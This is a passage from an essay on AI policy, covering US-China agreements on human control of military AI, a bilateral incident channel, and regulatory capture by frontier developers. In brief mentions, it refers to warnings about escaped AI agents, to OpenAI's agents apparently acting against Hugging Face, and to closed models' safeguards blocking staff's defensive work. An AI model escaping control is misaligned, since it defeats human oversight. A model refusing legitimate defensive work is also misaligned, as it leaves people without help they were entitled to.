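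On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent.

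Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

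The new US-China understanding may not require much. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which actions count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. Without a defined minimum, the 19-year-old with a red button in Bostrom's example might well count as sufficient human involvement.

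Bessent made his announcement in the last hours of the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, where the United States opposed a binding agreement. It was evidently more willing to endorse human control in talks with China than in a treaty with 127 other parties. Trump did say after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", which is friendlier to regulation than anything he had said in September. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

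The incident channel is the most useful result so far. What each side has to do is fairly clear, and a warning about escaped AI agents could help the other country even if the two agree on nothing else. The talks have not yet slowed anyone down, but they needed the attention of both presidents, which counts against the idea that political attention can only fuel a race.

### Regulatory capture

Early rules may also be bad because the regulated companies had too much influence over them, which economists call regulatory capture. Capture can produce rules that keep competitors out or rules so weak that they change nothing.

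Sam Altman made many people suspicious in May 2023 when he asked a Senate committee to create an agency to license the most capable AI models. OpenAI was one of the few companies that could easily have afforded a licence. Roytburg makes a similar point about the proposals that Altman and Dario Amodei took to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies, and both men sell closed models, whose weights they don't release.

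At the same meeting Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the bigger danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. His staff had tried to use closed American models to defend themselves against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Delangue has a commercial interest too, since his company hosts open models. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a complaint that also applies to American chip controls.

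The cost of complying with a rule can easily favour large companies. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 10%.

The large developers reply that they want the rules to apply only to companies like themselves. OpenAI said in 2023 that projects below a high capability threshold should be exempt from the licensing it proposed. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so in this example the cost would be at most 2%. This is a good answer to the charge that safety rules would crush small companies, if legislators keep the thresholds high. It is a weaker answer for open models, because a rule against publishing dangerous weights would affect everyone who builds on them, however small.

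How little the rules demand is better evidence of capture. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which lets developers write their own safety plans. Both companies may sincerely have thought the stricter bill was badly designed and the milder one sensible. But a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little would have taken the same positions, so its support for a bill is weak evidence that the bill is good. Support for a measure that could really hurt the company, such as giving outsiders the power to stop a release, is more convincing.

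A legislature that waits to regulate AI can still be captured by the industry. The UCLA article notes that a growing technology attracts people with an interest in it, who later resist control. In five years, frontier developers will probably have more money and more customers who depend on them. They already know more about their models than any government does, so a legislature that wants independent advice will have to hire its own experts before it writes the rules.
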